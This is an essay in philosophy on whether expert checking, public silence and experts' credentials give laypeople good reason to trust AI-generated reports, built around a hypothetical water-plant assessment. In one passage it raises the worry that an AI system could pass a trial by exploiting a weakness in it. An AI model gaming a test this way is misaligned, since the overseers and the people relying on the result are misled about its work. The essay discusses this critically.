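# Whether expert checking gives laypeople good reason to trust what they cannot check

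## The problem of relying on a check you cannot perform

Specialists check many claims for people who could not check them themselves. Auditors go through company accounts, referees read scientific papers before journals publish them, inspectors examine bridges and aircraft, and everyone else acts on the results. The people who depend on this work are laypeople, who lack the training to judge a given claim on its evidence. Nobody has time to train in more than a few fields, so everyone, including specialists, is a layperson on most subjects. Philosophers study this reliance as part of the epistemology of testimony, the study of what people can know from what others tell them.

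AI systems have enlarged the problem because they produce specialist work for people who cannot assess it. For example, a beginner who has an AI system build a spreadsheet model may lack the skill to evaluate it and so have to take its results on trust (*Claude for Excel is Transformative for Basic Spreadsheet Modeling and Analysis*, 2026). Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that as AI systems generate more information, its volume, speed and complexity may exceed what individuals can verify. People in this position often rely on the thought that somebody qualified could check the claim, or surely has. It is not obvious how much reason that thought gives them to believe the claim.

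Suppose a town asks an AI system how long its water treatment plant can keep running. The system works through twenty years of maintenance logs, pump readings and corrosion tests, and produces a long report concluding that the plant is safe for ten more years. The council accepts this, puts off building a new plant, and publishes the report with all the data. Only water engineers can verify the report, and a competent one could do so in a few weeks. A resident who drinks the water could read every page and still not know whether the conclusion is right.

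### Checkable, checked and passed

The resident might know any of three things about the report, and they give her very different amounts of reason to trust it. She might know only that it is checkable, meaning that a competent specialist could use the published data to establish whether it is right. She then knows only that any error could be found. She might know that a competent engineer has examined it, but not what the engineer found. The engineer could have found a cracked filter bed and described it in a letter that the council filed away. Or she might know that an engineer checked the report and that it passed, which is the only case in which she knows the result of the examination.

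It is easy to confuse being open to checking with having passed a check. When a council spokesman calls the report "fully open to independent review", he is saying that it can be checked, but a resident in a hurry may well think that it passed.

Even a pass does not prove that the plant is safe. The mathematician Terence Tao has asked how comfortable people would be with a cancer treatment devised by an AI system if the treatment had a formal certificate of correctness and had passed a phase 3 trial, but no human understood how the system had found it. Hullman (2026), in *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, takes the worry to be that the system may have passed by exploiting a weakness in the trial. Likewise, an engineer who puts the water report through the profession's standard tests learns that it satisfies them, but the report may have passed because of a gap in the tests.

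### Trust and warrant

The resident's trust in the report is a state of mind, which is different from having warrant, or good grounds, for believing it. She can trust the report without warrant, or have warrant and still not trust it.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) offers a test for distinguishing warranted from unwarranted trust. It defines trust in an AI system as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure how much people trust the system, change how good it is (by making it worse, say, or replacing it with one that always gives the right answer), and measure their trust again. If the trust doesn't change, something other than the system's trustworthiness was causing it. The paper's example is a polished interface. Well-funded systems tend to have both good interfaces and good predictions,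 but a user who trusts a system because of its interface would still trust it if its predictions became useless. A resident who believes the water report because its charts look good is in the same position. Her trust would be unwarranted even if the plant is sound and she never comes to harm.

Trust of this sort seems to be common. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature, 22 of 63 participants (34.9%) said after a short session that they would accept its summaries and reports without additional checking. This was stated intent, and trust was the study's lowest-scoring measure, but a third of users is a lot for a tool they had barely used. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) is closer to the resident's situation. Its participants rated how familiar they were with each problem before judging an AI system's answer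 to it. Those who knew the solution could verify the answer unaided. Those who thought they might solve the problem given more time were the most likely to accept a wrong answer when it came with a short explanation of its provenance. But people who could not solve the problem at all did much better with a summary of the system's reasoning than with the answer alone. The note a council would print on the cover of a report is roughly a short explanation of provenance, the kind that misled people in the study.

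Accepting correct outputs does not show that a user has good reason to trust them, either. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, point out that one user may accept a correct output after examining the evidence and another because the interface encouraged deference. An observer who counts only correct acceptances would score both users the same.

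The obvious remedy is to ask an engineer, but this raises what philosophers call the novice-expert problem. The resident would need the training she lacks to tell a good engineer from a bad one by the quality of their work. If one engineer passes the report and another condemns it, she cannot settle the dispute by checking the corrosion tables herself. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) asks whether novices can make justified judgments between rival experts while remaining novices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes an older dispute between reductionists, who think that another person's word needs support from perception, memory and inference before it can justify a belief, and anti-reductionists, who think it is a source of warrant in its own right. The resident does not need to settle that dispute, because even if every engineer's word deserves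 some credit by default, two engineers who contradict each other cannot both be right.

### The chain of verification

Usually the resident has no engineer's verdict. The report came out in March, it is now November, and nobody has raised an alarm. She is inclined to think that if something were wrong with the report, she would have heard by now.

The standard account of this reasoning is Sanford Goldberg's. Goldberg says a community provides "coverage" when it is reliable enough to make "if it were so, I would have heard by now" a sound inference. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list Goldberg's five conditions: a source exists, it covers the subject reliably, it has had enough time to report, it has reported nothing, and the listener would have received the news. They also agree with Axel Gelfert that news often has to pass through a series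 of sources before it reaches the person relying on it.

The water plant's chain of verification has four steps, and an error reaches the public only if it goes undetected at every step.

Laypeople can rely on an expert check only if an expert actually does it. A professor of engineering in the next city has the skill but no particular reason to spend three weeks on it, and the town's own engineer, who does have a reason, is busy. Each may assume that the other has done it.

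The detection rate is the share of real errors that a checker finds when looking. It can be low even for a conscientious checker if the mistake is something like a plausible but wrong assumption about how fast a certain alloy corrodes.

Whoever notices a problem has to report it to someone other than the client. A consultant might not do this if they hope for more work from the council or have signed a confidentiality agreement.

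The report also has to reach the resident. If the town's newspaper has closed and the warning is left in a subcommittee's minutes, she hears nothing, just as she would if the plant were sound.

Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, applies similar reasoning to objections to scientific claims. A layperson may dismiss an objection that experts have not visibly answered if she is justified in believing that they would have addressed it if it were worth addressing, that it would have changed their minds if it were good enough, and that she would have heard if they had changed their minds. Levy concedes that the last condition often fails. If climate scientists changed their estimate of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet from 2.5–4 degrees to 2.45–3.98, the general public would not hear about it. Levy thinks press coverage still protects the broad outlines of beliefs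 that matter to public policy. The water plant does not fit this division well, because it matters greatly to the people who drink from it but is too small and technical for the national press to cover.

A lack of objections is also worthless as evidence if nobody looked for problems. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens 2011) shows that failing to find evidence of something counts against it, provided that one searched and that the evidence was more likely to turn up if the thing was there than if it was not. Seeing no bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has come by, but not if one never went outside or if a friend staying in the cabin likes to cover up tracks. The first case is like a report that no engineer opened, and the second is like a finding that the council suppressed.

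### What silence is worth

Stephens's argument gives the direction in which silence should move a belief and leaves open how far. For that one needs two numbers. Let e be the chance that the report is wrong before anyone has checked it, and let s be the chance that an error, if there is one, would have come to the resident's attention by now:

s = (chance that someone checks) × (detection rate) × (chance that the report arrives)

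The last factor covers both the checker's speaking up and the news getting through. The chance that the report is wrong, given that the resident has heard nothing, is then

e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

If e is 20%, then 200 of a thousand such reports are wrong. Suppose the chain is weak, so that half the reports get a check, checkers find 30% of the errors in those, and 80% of their findings reach the public. Then s is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.12, and the public hears about 24 of the 200 errors. That leaves 976 reports with no public alarm, of which 176 are wrong, so eight months without an alarm lower the resident's chance of having a wrong report from 20% to 18.0%.

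| What the resident has to go on | s | Chance that the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable report that nobody would check | 0 | 20.0% |
| Silence, weak chain (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.8) | 0.12 | 18.0% |
| A known pass, detection rate 30% | 0.30 | 14.9% |
| Silence, strong chain (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95) | 0.81 | 4.5% |
| A known pass, detection rate 90% | 0.90 | 2.4% |

The numbers are invented to show how the cases compare, and 20% is not an estimate of how often AI systems get such things wrong. When the resident knows that an engineer checked the report and honestly reported a pass, there is no uncertainty about whether anyone looked or whether the news arrived, so s is simply the detection rate. A known pass from a good checker leaves a 2.4% chance of error. A known pass from a poor checker leaves 14.9%, much more than silence leaves in a town with a strong chain. Because s is a product, it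 can never exceed its smallest factor. If only half the reports get a check, perfect detection and perfect publicity would still leave an 11.1% chance of error.

The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is that checkers never warn about a sound report. If they sometimes do, silence is weaker evidence for the resident that the report is sound, and if they condemned sound and unsound reports equally often, it would be no evidence at all. The second, more worrying assumption is that the steps are independent. A council with something to hide may also keep engineers away. Suppose that in the strong chain checkers examine 95% of all reports but only half of the faulty ones. Silence then leaves a 12.5% chance of error, whereas the formula gives 4.5% if it uses the overall rate.

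The resident does not know s. Levy accepts that coverage supports a belief only when the experts and news channels are reliable, and that a person may be unable to tell from her own position whether they are. Residents of a town with a strong chain and residents of a town with a weak one can give the same reasons and feel equally sure. Someone deciding whether to drink the water has a practical reason to find out how strong her town's chain is.

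Checking can help her even if it never catches an error. If the firm that runs the AI system expects engineers to examine its report, it may take more care before publishing, which would lower e. This deterrence works only if the firm believes that someone might find a mistake. If e fell from 20% to 5%, even the weak chain would leave only a 4.4% chance of error, about the same as the strong chain leaves without deterrence.

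### Four answers

Some writers hold that a layperson may believe a claim as long as anyone is free to attack it in public and experts stand ready to defend it. Marchal and colleagues want the claims of AI systems to be auditable and open to rebuttal in this way. Others think that laypeople can judge the checkers by outward signs, such as their credentials, their past record and whom they work for. A more pessimistic view is that checking only moves trust from the AI system to the engineer, so that the layperson's reliance remains "blind", in the philosopher John Hardwig's word. The most demanding view is that people must be able to check for themselves. Karnatak and colleagues move towards this view by requiring that users be able to inspect and contest what an AI system tells them.

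The disagreement is partly about what warrant requires, but much of it is about facts. If hardly anyone checks what is open to checking, or if checkers miss most of the errors in front of them, openness gives the resident little more than the weak chain, unless the threat of a check keeps producers careful. If checkers bias their findings to please whoever pays them, a reported pass loses much of its value, and the pessimists' case is stronger. Judging checkers by outward signs works only if a layperson can tell a real check from a counterfeit one, which looks like a check but involves no competent or honest examination.

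## The view that openness to expert challenge is enough

The classic case for this view is in *On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill. Mill holds that even our best-warranted beliefs rest on nothing firmer than "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". If nobody were allowed to question Newton's physics, for example, he says people could not feel as sure of it as they did.

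Mill thinks that on any question whose answer is not obvious, ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge it at all, and the hundredth is only comparatively better. If people nevertheless hold mostly reasonable opinions, he thinks this is because they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. So people can rely on human judgment only while the means of correcting it remain available. A belief that nobody is allowed to challenge lacks those means, even if it is true.

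This makes freedom to object a necessary condition of warrant. Laypeople deciding whether to rely on a claim also need to know whether it is sufficient, and Mill is less clear about that. He says that if nobody accepts the invitation to object, or if somebody does and fails, people are still far from certain but have done the best they can, and may rely on having come as near to the truth as their age allows. That would justify relying on a water report that no engineer has opened as much as on one that an engineer has tried hard to fault. Yet Mill's own examples involve actual challenges. The Catholic Church hears a devil's advocate before it makes anyone a saint, and the wise man whose judgment deserves confidence has looked for objections. Physicists had been testing Newton's theory for more than 170 years when Mill wrote. A theory that famous is almost certain to be challenged if people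 are free to challenge it, which may be why Mill saw no need to distinguish between being open to challenge and having survived it.

### An opponent Mill anticipated

Mill imagines an opponent who thinks ordinary people need not hear the objections to their beliefs, because "it is enough if there is always somebody capable of answering them". On this view, simple minds can learn the obvious grounds of a doctrine and trust authority for the rest, confident that specially trained people have answered every objection so far, or could if they tried. Most people today treat engineering and medicine in roughly this way.

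Mill replies that even this opponent needs free discussion. The opponent grants that people should have some rational assurance that objections have been answered satisfactorily. But specialists cannot answer an objection that nobody was free to state, and nobody can know that an answer is satisfactory unless objectors have a chance to show that it isn't. Mill also considers a compromise he attributes to the Catholic Church, in which trusted clergy read heretical books to refute them, while the laity need special permission to read them. He thinks this cannot work in Protestant countries, where each person is responsible for choosing a religion, and that in practice nobody can keep the public from reading what the educated read.

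Mill's point about giving objectors a chance to respond offers laypeople a way to follow a debate they cannot judge. The resident cannot tell whether the council's engineer has properly answered a complaint about corrosion rates, but she can see whether the person who complained is satisfied. This works as long as objectors are competent and honest enough to give up when they have lost. Most well-established theories have some critics who never give up, however good the answer.

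### Whether experts must answer bad objections

In 2021 the philosopher Ava Thomas Wright found in Mill an argument for people who cannot judge the evidence. As Levy sets it out, Wright holds that scientists have direct warrant for their claims because they can assess the evidence. Laypeople can't, so they have only what Wright calls social testimonial warrant, which comes from justified trust in the scientists. That trust is justified only if laypeople have assurance that experts can answer every objection that might undermine their proof. But laypeople cannot tell which objections those are, so if a censor removed only the foolish ones, they could not know that the censor had stopped there. Wright concludes that even flat-earthers must not be censored.

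Wright reads Mill as holding that scientists can establish scientific truths from evidence and good reasoning, without continuing debate. Mill's text does not fully support this reading. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side, but he says that even in natural science another explanation of the same facts is always possible, such as phlogiston instead of oxygen. He adds that people do not understand the grounds of their opinion until they know why the alternative fails. This does not undermine Wright's argument about laypeople, because they cannot assess the evidence either way.

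Hrishikesh Joshi, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, went further in a 2025 article in the journal *Analysis*. According to Levy, Joshi argues that freedom to object is not enough, and that laypeople must also see experts answer the objections, including the bad ones. Otherwise, laypeople cannot tell whether experts are ignoring a critic because the criticism is silly or because they have no answer.

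Joshi thinks experts are in the same position as laypeople on almost everything. Their expertise covers a "sub-sub-field", so a specialist in clouds has to take most of ocean chemistry on trust. So if objections go unanswered, nearly everyone loses warrant for nearly everything. Levy adds that specialists could then lose warrant even in their own narrow field, because they use tools they do not fully understand on data they gathered with other people.

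Joshi's requirement would be hard to meet. Anyone with an AI system can now write objections faster than specialists can answer them, and if the specialists skipped the bad ones, laypeople would lose their warrant for trust.

### Levy's reply

Levy argues that if Joshi is right about the problem, answering objections will not solve it. People who cannot tell a good objection from a bad one cannot tell a good answer from "obfuscating bullshit" either. Suppose a retired chemist writes to the town's newspaper that the water report used the wrong corrosion rate, and the firm that runs the AI system replies with four pages on the chemistry of alloys. The resident can assess neither the letter nor the four pages, so she learns from the exchange itself only that the firm replied.

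Levy instead adapts Goldberg's idea of coverage to objections. On this view, a layperson can dismiss an objection without ever seeing a reply to it, provided they are justified in believing that the experts would have dealt with it properly by now if it were any good.

Coverage is a demanding condition because, when it holds, not hearing a claim is as informative as hearing it. According to *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, coverage means that, for a high proportion of the claims in question, a person who relies on a source has evidence for a claim if and only if the claim is true. Where this holds, a lack of good evidence for a claim is good evidence against it. Goldberg gives an example in a column for the Illinois Times. Someone who has not heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can conclude that it is probably still standing.

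In the same column Goldberg describes a friend who used this reasoning and got the wrong answer. When Goldberg mentioned the large fall in extreme world poverty over the past two decades, the friend confidently denied it, reasoning that he would have heard about it if it had happened. But the fall had attracted relatively little news coverage, so his not having heard of it was almost no evidence against it.

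The first two of Levy's three conditions are that experts take up objections that deserve an answer and change their minds when an objection is good enough. Levy argues that believing both is part of believing that the experts are reliable, and he offers no separate evidence for either. Laypeople have warrant for scientific claims only if they are justified in thinking the experts reliable, so anyone who has that warrant is already justified in believing both. Levy accepts that, as a consequence, even strong evidence that no expert has answered an objection need not trouble a layperson.

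This is a good answer to Joshi, who tried to show that unanswered objections destroy warrant that laypeople would otherwise have. It is less useful to someone who does not yet know whether the experts are reliable, because their reliability is a premise of the argument.

The third condition, that the layperson would have heard about a change of mind, also depends on journalists and others who pass on news. Levy's climate example showed that small revisions to important figures may never reach the public, and large revisions on obscure subjects may not either. In 2006 Walter Friedrich and colleagues used radiocarbon to date the Bronze Age eruption of the Santorini volcano to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. Levy says that if a video put the eruption around 2500 BCE, he could not dismiss the video by reasoning that he would have heard about the change, because he has no reason to think that the press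 would rush to report a new date.

### Feeling covered and being covered

Levy's account is reliabilist, because it makes warrant depend on how reliable the experts and news channels are, whether or not the believer can tell. Mill, Wright and Joshi want laypeople to have evidence they can see for themselves that the experts are trustworthy.

The difference matters when the experts are wrong. In the late 1940s, the Soviet state backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics and punished biologists who disagreed. A Soviet reader could have dismissed a foreign geneticist's criticism by thinking that Soviet biologists would have taken it up if it were any good. A reader who dismisses a bad objection to climate science today may reason the same way and feel just as confident. Levy concedes that two such people may not differ in any relevant way from the inside. He thinks people have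 to accept this because nobody can do without trusting experts. He also thinks there is at least some indirect evidence that science in general is reliable.

Levy may well be right about what warrant consists in. But the Soviet reader was wrong about whether biologists were free to speak, and he could have discovered this without learning any genetics. A layperson who wants to know whether she has coverage can at least ask similar questions about her own experts and newspapers.

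### An AI report that matters only locally

Levy's conditions apply to objections that somebody has already made, and in eight months the resident has heard none. Suppose the retired chemist's letter does appear. On climate change, thousands of researchers work on the same questions, and journals and an international panel exist partly to deal with challenges, but no research community studies one town's pumps. The AI firm might answer the chemist, or it might decide that a letter in a local newspaper is not worth a reply. There is also no settled body of expert opinion for the letter to change. The AI system's conclusion will stay as it is unless someone asks the system to look again, and the council has already put off building a new plant.

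Even if the chemist persuaded every water engineer in the region, the resident might not hear about it. Goldberg calls this kind of inference the "no news shortcut" and thinks it is particularly risky for local news, because many people still expect the amount of coverage they had before so many local outlets closed.

Some parts of the report are more exposed to expert challenge than others. The report relies on general claims, such as that chlorine kills bacteria and that acidic water can draw lead out of old pipes. Many specialists work with these claims every day, and newspapers would report it if they turned out to be false. This scrutiny gives the resident reason to trust the textbook engineering in the report, but not the step where the AI system applies it to twenty years of the town's maintenance logs. A report can get all its general claims right and still misread a pump log. If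 she looks up the parts she can confirm and finds them correct, she may trust the rest more than she should.

Residents can sometimes supply evidence that the engineers lack. In an earlier article, *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi mentions that some people conclude from the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, that assessing a city's water may take both treatment experts and residents who can observe what comes out of their taps. Residents' observations would help with brown or foul-smelling water, but not with a filter bed that is going to crack in six years.

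### Social pressure and silence

That article is mainly about what happens when people have reasons to keep evidence to themselves. Joshi imagines three engineers responsible for a dam that local politicians are proud of. All three know that the dam is well designed and made of the proper materials. One also knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe has been poorly maintained. If each fact carries the same weight, each engineer has two reasons to think the dam will hold and one to think it will break. Together they have two reasons to think it will hold and three to think it will break. But nobody wants to cast doubt on the dam, so they never put their evidence together.

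A resident who infers from the silence that the dam is safe would be wrong, yet the engineers would not be lying if they told her it was safe, because none of them has concluded that anything is wrong. This makes Joshi's example worse than ordinary suppression, in which engineers find faults and keep quiet. If ordinary suppression hid half the faults that would otherwise have come to light in the previous section's strong chain, the chance of error given silence would be 12.9% instead of 4.5%. In Joshi's example, the pressure has made engineers less likely to detect faults as well as less likely to report them.

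Joshi concludes that knowing about such pressure is in itself a reason to be less confident of the claim it protects. He compares it to drawing ten marbles from the top of a jar of a hundred. If eight are blue and two are red, most of the marbles in the jar are probably blue. But if the red marbles are heavier and someone has shaken the jar, they will have sunk, and the sample is much weaker evidence of what the jar holds. It might even suggest that most are red, since two were at the top despite their weight. Similarly, an engineer who criticises the water report at some risk to her career deserves more attention than one who does so at no risk.

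The pressure can also come from social stigma, which Mill thought restrained people more effectively than the law did in the England of his time. He compared being shut out of one's livelihood to being in prison. How much stigma restrains people depends on whether they have somewhere else to go. In *What is the Point of Free Speech?*, Joshi imagines three universities with different ideologies. A researcher whose findings are unwelcome at one can move to another, but not if all three share an ideology. Protecting the jobs of established academics does not fully solve this, because younger dissenters may never be hired. A water engineer in a region with only two or three employers is in a similar position if none of them wants to hear that the plant is failing.

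Some pressure improves the evidence, as when a journal rejects papers with sloppy statistics. Joshi objects to pressure that depends on the conclusion, as when a profession shuns someone for a careful study with an unpopular result. He also allows that experts can help the public by warning about misleading evidence, such as a small study that seems to link a vaccine to autism, and that social pressure on people who spread such evidence may help too. But this works only if the experts, unlike the dam engineers, have been free to share evidence among themselves. Joshi admits that it is often hard to tell which kind of pressure is at work.

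Levy thinks that coverage can survive some censorship. A layperson may keep her warrant even if social media companies and newspapers refuse to carry certain objections, as long as she is justified in believing that the experts have considered them and found them inadequate. The dam example shows why this condition matters. Keeping an objection from the public need not damage the experts' evidence, but if experts also learn that raising it is bad for their careers, the condition may fail without anyone outside the field noticing.

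Joshi suggests being most suspicious where members of a field have an emotional stake in the answer. He describes a dictatorship in which economists who criticised the economy have disappeared. Its citizens can believe the meteorologists about tomorrow's weather but should doubt the economists' growth figures, even if they cannot find a mistake in them. In freer countries the penalties are milder, but Joshi expects the same pattern on moral and political questions.

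This is a problem for Levy's claim that coverage protects beliefs where it really matters. The press is most likely to report a change in expert opinion on subjects the public cares about, and those are often the subjects on which experts have most to lose by dissenting. A lack of reported dissent is the strongest evidence for a belief when the subject interests journalists and dissenting doesn't make enemies of colleagues. Weather forecasting fits that description better than economic policy does. The water report's subject is too obscure for anyone outside the town to report on, and it is heated inside the town because the council has staked its budget and reputation on the plant lasting ten more years.

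## The view that laypeople can judge the checkers by outward signs

The resident cannot count on the press or a research community to vet the water report, but she can still look at the people who do vet it. Suppose the council hires an engineer who passes the report, and a residents' group hires another who says the filter beds will crack within six years. Even though she cannot redo either engineer's calculations, she may be able to tell which engineer is more likely to be right.

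Hardwig thinks that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman replied that a layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion may have other reasons to think that the expert's reasons are good. He names five sources of these: how the experts perform in argument, how many other experts agree with each, how those who assess experts rate them (including by awarding degrees and licences), what interests and biases the experts have, and how often they have been right before.

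Most of what an engineer says in an argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can assess it. But a layperson can notice when one engineer rebuts every objection and the other never does, which Goldman takes as an inconclusive sign that the first has more expertise. He is more wary of quick, smooth replies, because coached witnesses can give them too. Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, doubts that performance in argument counts for much, since a quack may do as well as a competent expert, and only another expert could tell whether the rebuttals were any good. Grundmann seems right about technical exchanges, but the resident does learn something if the council's engineer cannot explain why the corrosion tests stopped four years ago.

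An engineer's licence shows that other engineers once judged its holder competent, but the holder may no longer be competent. Grundmann mentions Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS.

Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. In the resident's case, both engineers told their clients what the clients hoped to hear, so knowing who paid them gives her little reason to believe one over the other. She would have had more reason to believe the council's own engineer if that engineer had condemned the report. Goldman adds that a bias shared by a whole profession is much harder to spot, because everyone a layperson might ask for a second opinion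 has it too.

### Claims that anyone can check later

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. He argues that laypeople can sometimes check an expert's past answers without sharing the expertise, because a claim that only experts can assess at one time may be open to everyone at another. Hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. If somebody keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can infer that this person knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Experts who have proved themselves in this way can train others and vouch for them, which gives laypeople some reason to take credentials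 and agreement among experts seriously.

The resident could ask what became of other plants that each engineer passed. Suppose that 20% of such plants are faulty and that every fault shows within ten years. An engineer who passes everything has an 11% chance of passing ten plants without a failure, while one who catches 90% of faults has a 78% chance. A clean record of ten is therefore about seven times as likely for the careful engineer. If only 2% of plants were faulty, the chances would be 82% and 98%, and a clean record would hardly distinguish the two.

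Condemnations are harder to score than passes, because if a council replaces a condemned plant, nobody finds out how long it would have lasted. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, makes a similar point about car mechanics. New brake pads that work well are evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. Grundmann also points out that experts in many fields, such as history and mathematics, don't make predictions of this sort, and that scientists confirm many other predictions in laboratories, with results that laypeople can't follow.

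Even perfect records can mislead if experts use them to decide whom to copy. In *Track Records*, Huang simulated scientists who estimate a coin's bias from their own tosses and can see how well everyone else has predicted so far. When they moved their opinions towards those of the best predictors, the group became less accurate than when each scientist relied only on their own tosses. Esteem also became a much poorer guide to accuracy. Some scientists had good early records by luck and others copied them. Once opinions had converged, later predictions barely showed which scientists were better. Accuracy improved greatly when everyone waited for fifty tosses before listening to anyone else. The model is very simple, but it gives the resident a reason to ask how long an engineer's record is, not only how highly other engineers think of it.

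### When a second opinion adds evidence

Suppose the resident finds another engineer who agrees that the plant is sound. Goldman warns against simply counting heads. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. It multiplies the odds that the first expert is right by

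P(second agrees | first is right) / P(second agrees | first is wrong)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 reports are faulty. The first engineer passes all 800 sound reports and 80 of the faulty ones, so 9.1% of the passed reports are faulty, and the odds that a passed report is sound are 10 to 1. A second engineer who copies the first signs all 880. The ratio of the share of sound reports signed to the share of faulty ones signed is then 1, and the odds stay the same. This is also true if the second engineer signs a random half of the 880. But a second engineer who makes a separate check and catches 60% of the remaining faulty reports signs all 800 sound reports and only 32 of the 80 faulty ones. The ratio is then 2.5, and the odds rise to 25 to 1.

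| Second signature | Chance that the report is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 9.1% |
| From an engineer who copies the first | 9.1% |
| From an engineer with similar blind spots, who catches 10% of what the first missed | 8.3% |
| From an engineer who makes a separate check and catches 60% | 3.8% |
| From someone who never opens the report but endorses only the better engineers | 2.4% |

The last row comes from an objection to Goldman. Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that a wholly dependent opinion can still add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain the objection with a weather forecaster whose followers take every forecast on trust. If the followers are good at judging meteorologists, even though they are poor at meteorology, their agreement is evidence that this forecaster is worth following.

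Suppose the first engineer's 60% detection rate is an average across engineers, half of whom catch 90% of faults and half 30%, and the resident cannot tell which kind she has. If a retired colleague can tell, and endorses only the better kind, an endorsement reduces the chance of error to 2.4%, even if the colleague has not read the report. Coady is right that such a person adds evidence, but Goldman's ratio can account for this, because the colleague is four times as likely to endorse a correct pass as a mistaken one. The resident needs to know whether the people who agree with an expert took any care in choosing whom to follow.

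The same reasoning applies when several AI models check one another's work. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman, Dawn, who tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, and millions of people who go by the birds' strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a bird is female and the millions say it is male, Barnett thinks a bystander should consider the two equally likely. Once one of the millions has answered, the bystander can predict what the rest will say, so their answers add no further evidence.

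Ten copies of one AI model are in nearly the same position as the millions. Their answers may vary enough to expose a careless slip in the water report, but if the model has learned the wrong corrosion rate for an alloy, all ten will probably use it. Models from different companies may share the mistake if they learned from the same sources. The value of a second model's check depends on how many of the first model's errors it catches, which engineers could measure by planting known faults in reports. The resident can ask whether anyone has run such a test, though she cannot run it herself.

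### Citizens as judges of experts

In 2011 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson applied criteria like Goldman's to democracy, where citizens have to decide on policies that depend on science they cannot assess. According to Levy, Anderson thinks citizens can do this because they have a "second-order capacity" to tell reliable experts from unreliable ones. A web search will show where someone stands in a hierarchy that rises from people with a first degree to those with doctorates, then to active researchers and winners of major awards. Grundmann takes a list of warning signs from Anderson, such as past fraud, misrepresenting opponents, citing only favourable evidence and avoiding peer review. Anderson thinks citizens who misjudge experts are mostly able to use the criteria but not disposed to, and she recommends more discussion across party lines.

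Johnny Brennan's 2020 version is more guarded. Brennan wants people to examine how they judge experts, in the hope that they will get better at it, but admits that some judgments are hard. For example, the physicist William Happer denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan thinks Happer is speaking outside his field, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the difficulty is worse than Brennan realises, because climate science uses a good deal of physics. Similarly, if the residents' engineer specialised in bridges, the residents would have to know how much of what is true of concrete in bridges is also true of filter beds.

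An engineer who is right about the plant may still be wrong about what the town should do. Bennett, in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, distinguishes believing experts from following their recommendations, which raises further difficulties. Whether to put off building a new plant depends partly on how much risk the residents will accept and what else the town needs the money for.

### Levy's objection

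Levy accepts that the five signs are marks of reliable experts and that people use them. But he objects that using them well in an ongoing dispute takes expertise that laypeople lack.

Well-prepared debaters will outshine genuine experts who are not skilled at debating. Agreement among experts counts only if they are independent enough, but scientists constantly have to rely on one another, and how much they should do so varies by field. So a layperson can't show that climate sceptics are wrong when they say that groupthink produced the scientific consensus. A layperson who asks others to assess the experts must then decide which assessors to trust. Credentials don't settle the matter either, because people on both sides of many lasting disputes have impressive ones. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, supported industry-backed campaigns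 against mainstream science.

Levy thinks laypeople can't easily compare experts' interests, because climate scientists also depend on grants and want prestige. The tobacco industry paid for research into real but rare causes of lung cancer other than smoking, and it takes expertise to see why that money was corrupting and government grants are not. Track records can be just as hard to judge. Researchers still disagree about how the 2008 recession affected death rates, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to measure.

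Experts who pass judgment on a dispute in another field are doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing. They are usually unreliable when they do this, and Levy argues that laypeople who pick a side in an expert dispute are doing much the same thing with less training. Laypeople who realise this have a reason to doubt their conclusion.

Levy argues that people use the signs to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the leading universities will trust the professors they appoint, and someone who trusts a rival set of institutes will trust the people those institutes honour. The second person may check credentials just as carefully but still trust the wrong experts, because their trust in the institutes was misplaced. Levy would rather change people's surroundings, so that genuine experts are more visible than charlatans, than give laypeople more advice on choosing experts.

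### How far track records can ground trust

Goldman's side can reply that laypeople can see a predicted eclipse darken the sky without knowing any astronomy or already trusting astronomers. Levy grants that some track records are this easy to read, but says disputes about them don't last because people have already used the records to settle them. This concession means that outward signs can ground trust, and that Levy finds them useless partly because he looks at the disputes they failed to settle.

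Levy is more convincing about how far such trust can extend. A laboratory that is always right about whether today's water is safe has not shown that it can predict when a filter bed will crack. Grundmann tries to cover more fields by letting laypeople treat working scientists as experts and follow their consensus, unless they learn that science has stopped selecting its members properly. But this requires laypeople to trust the selection process, which is closer to Levy's view than to Goldman's.

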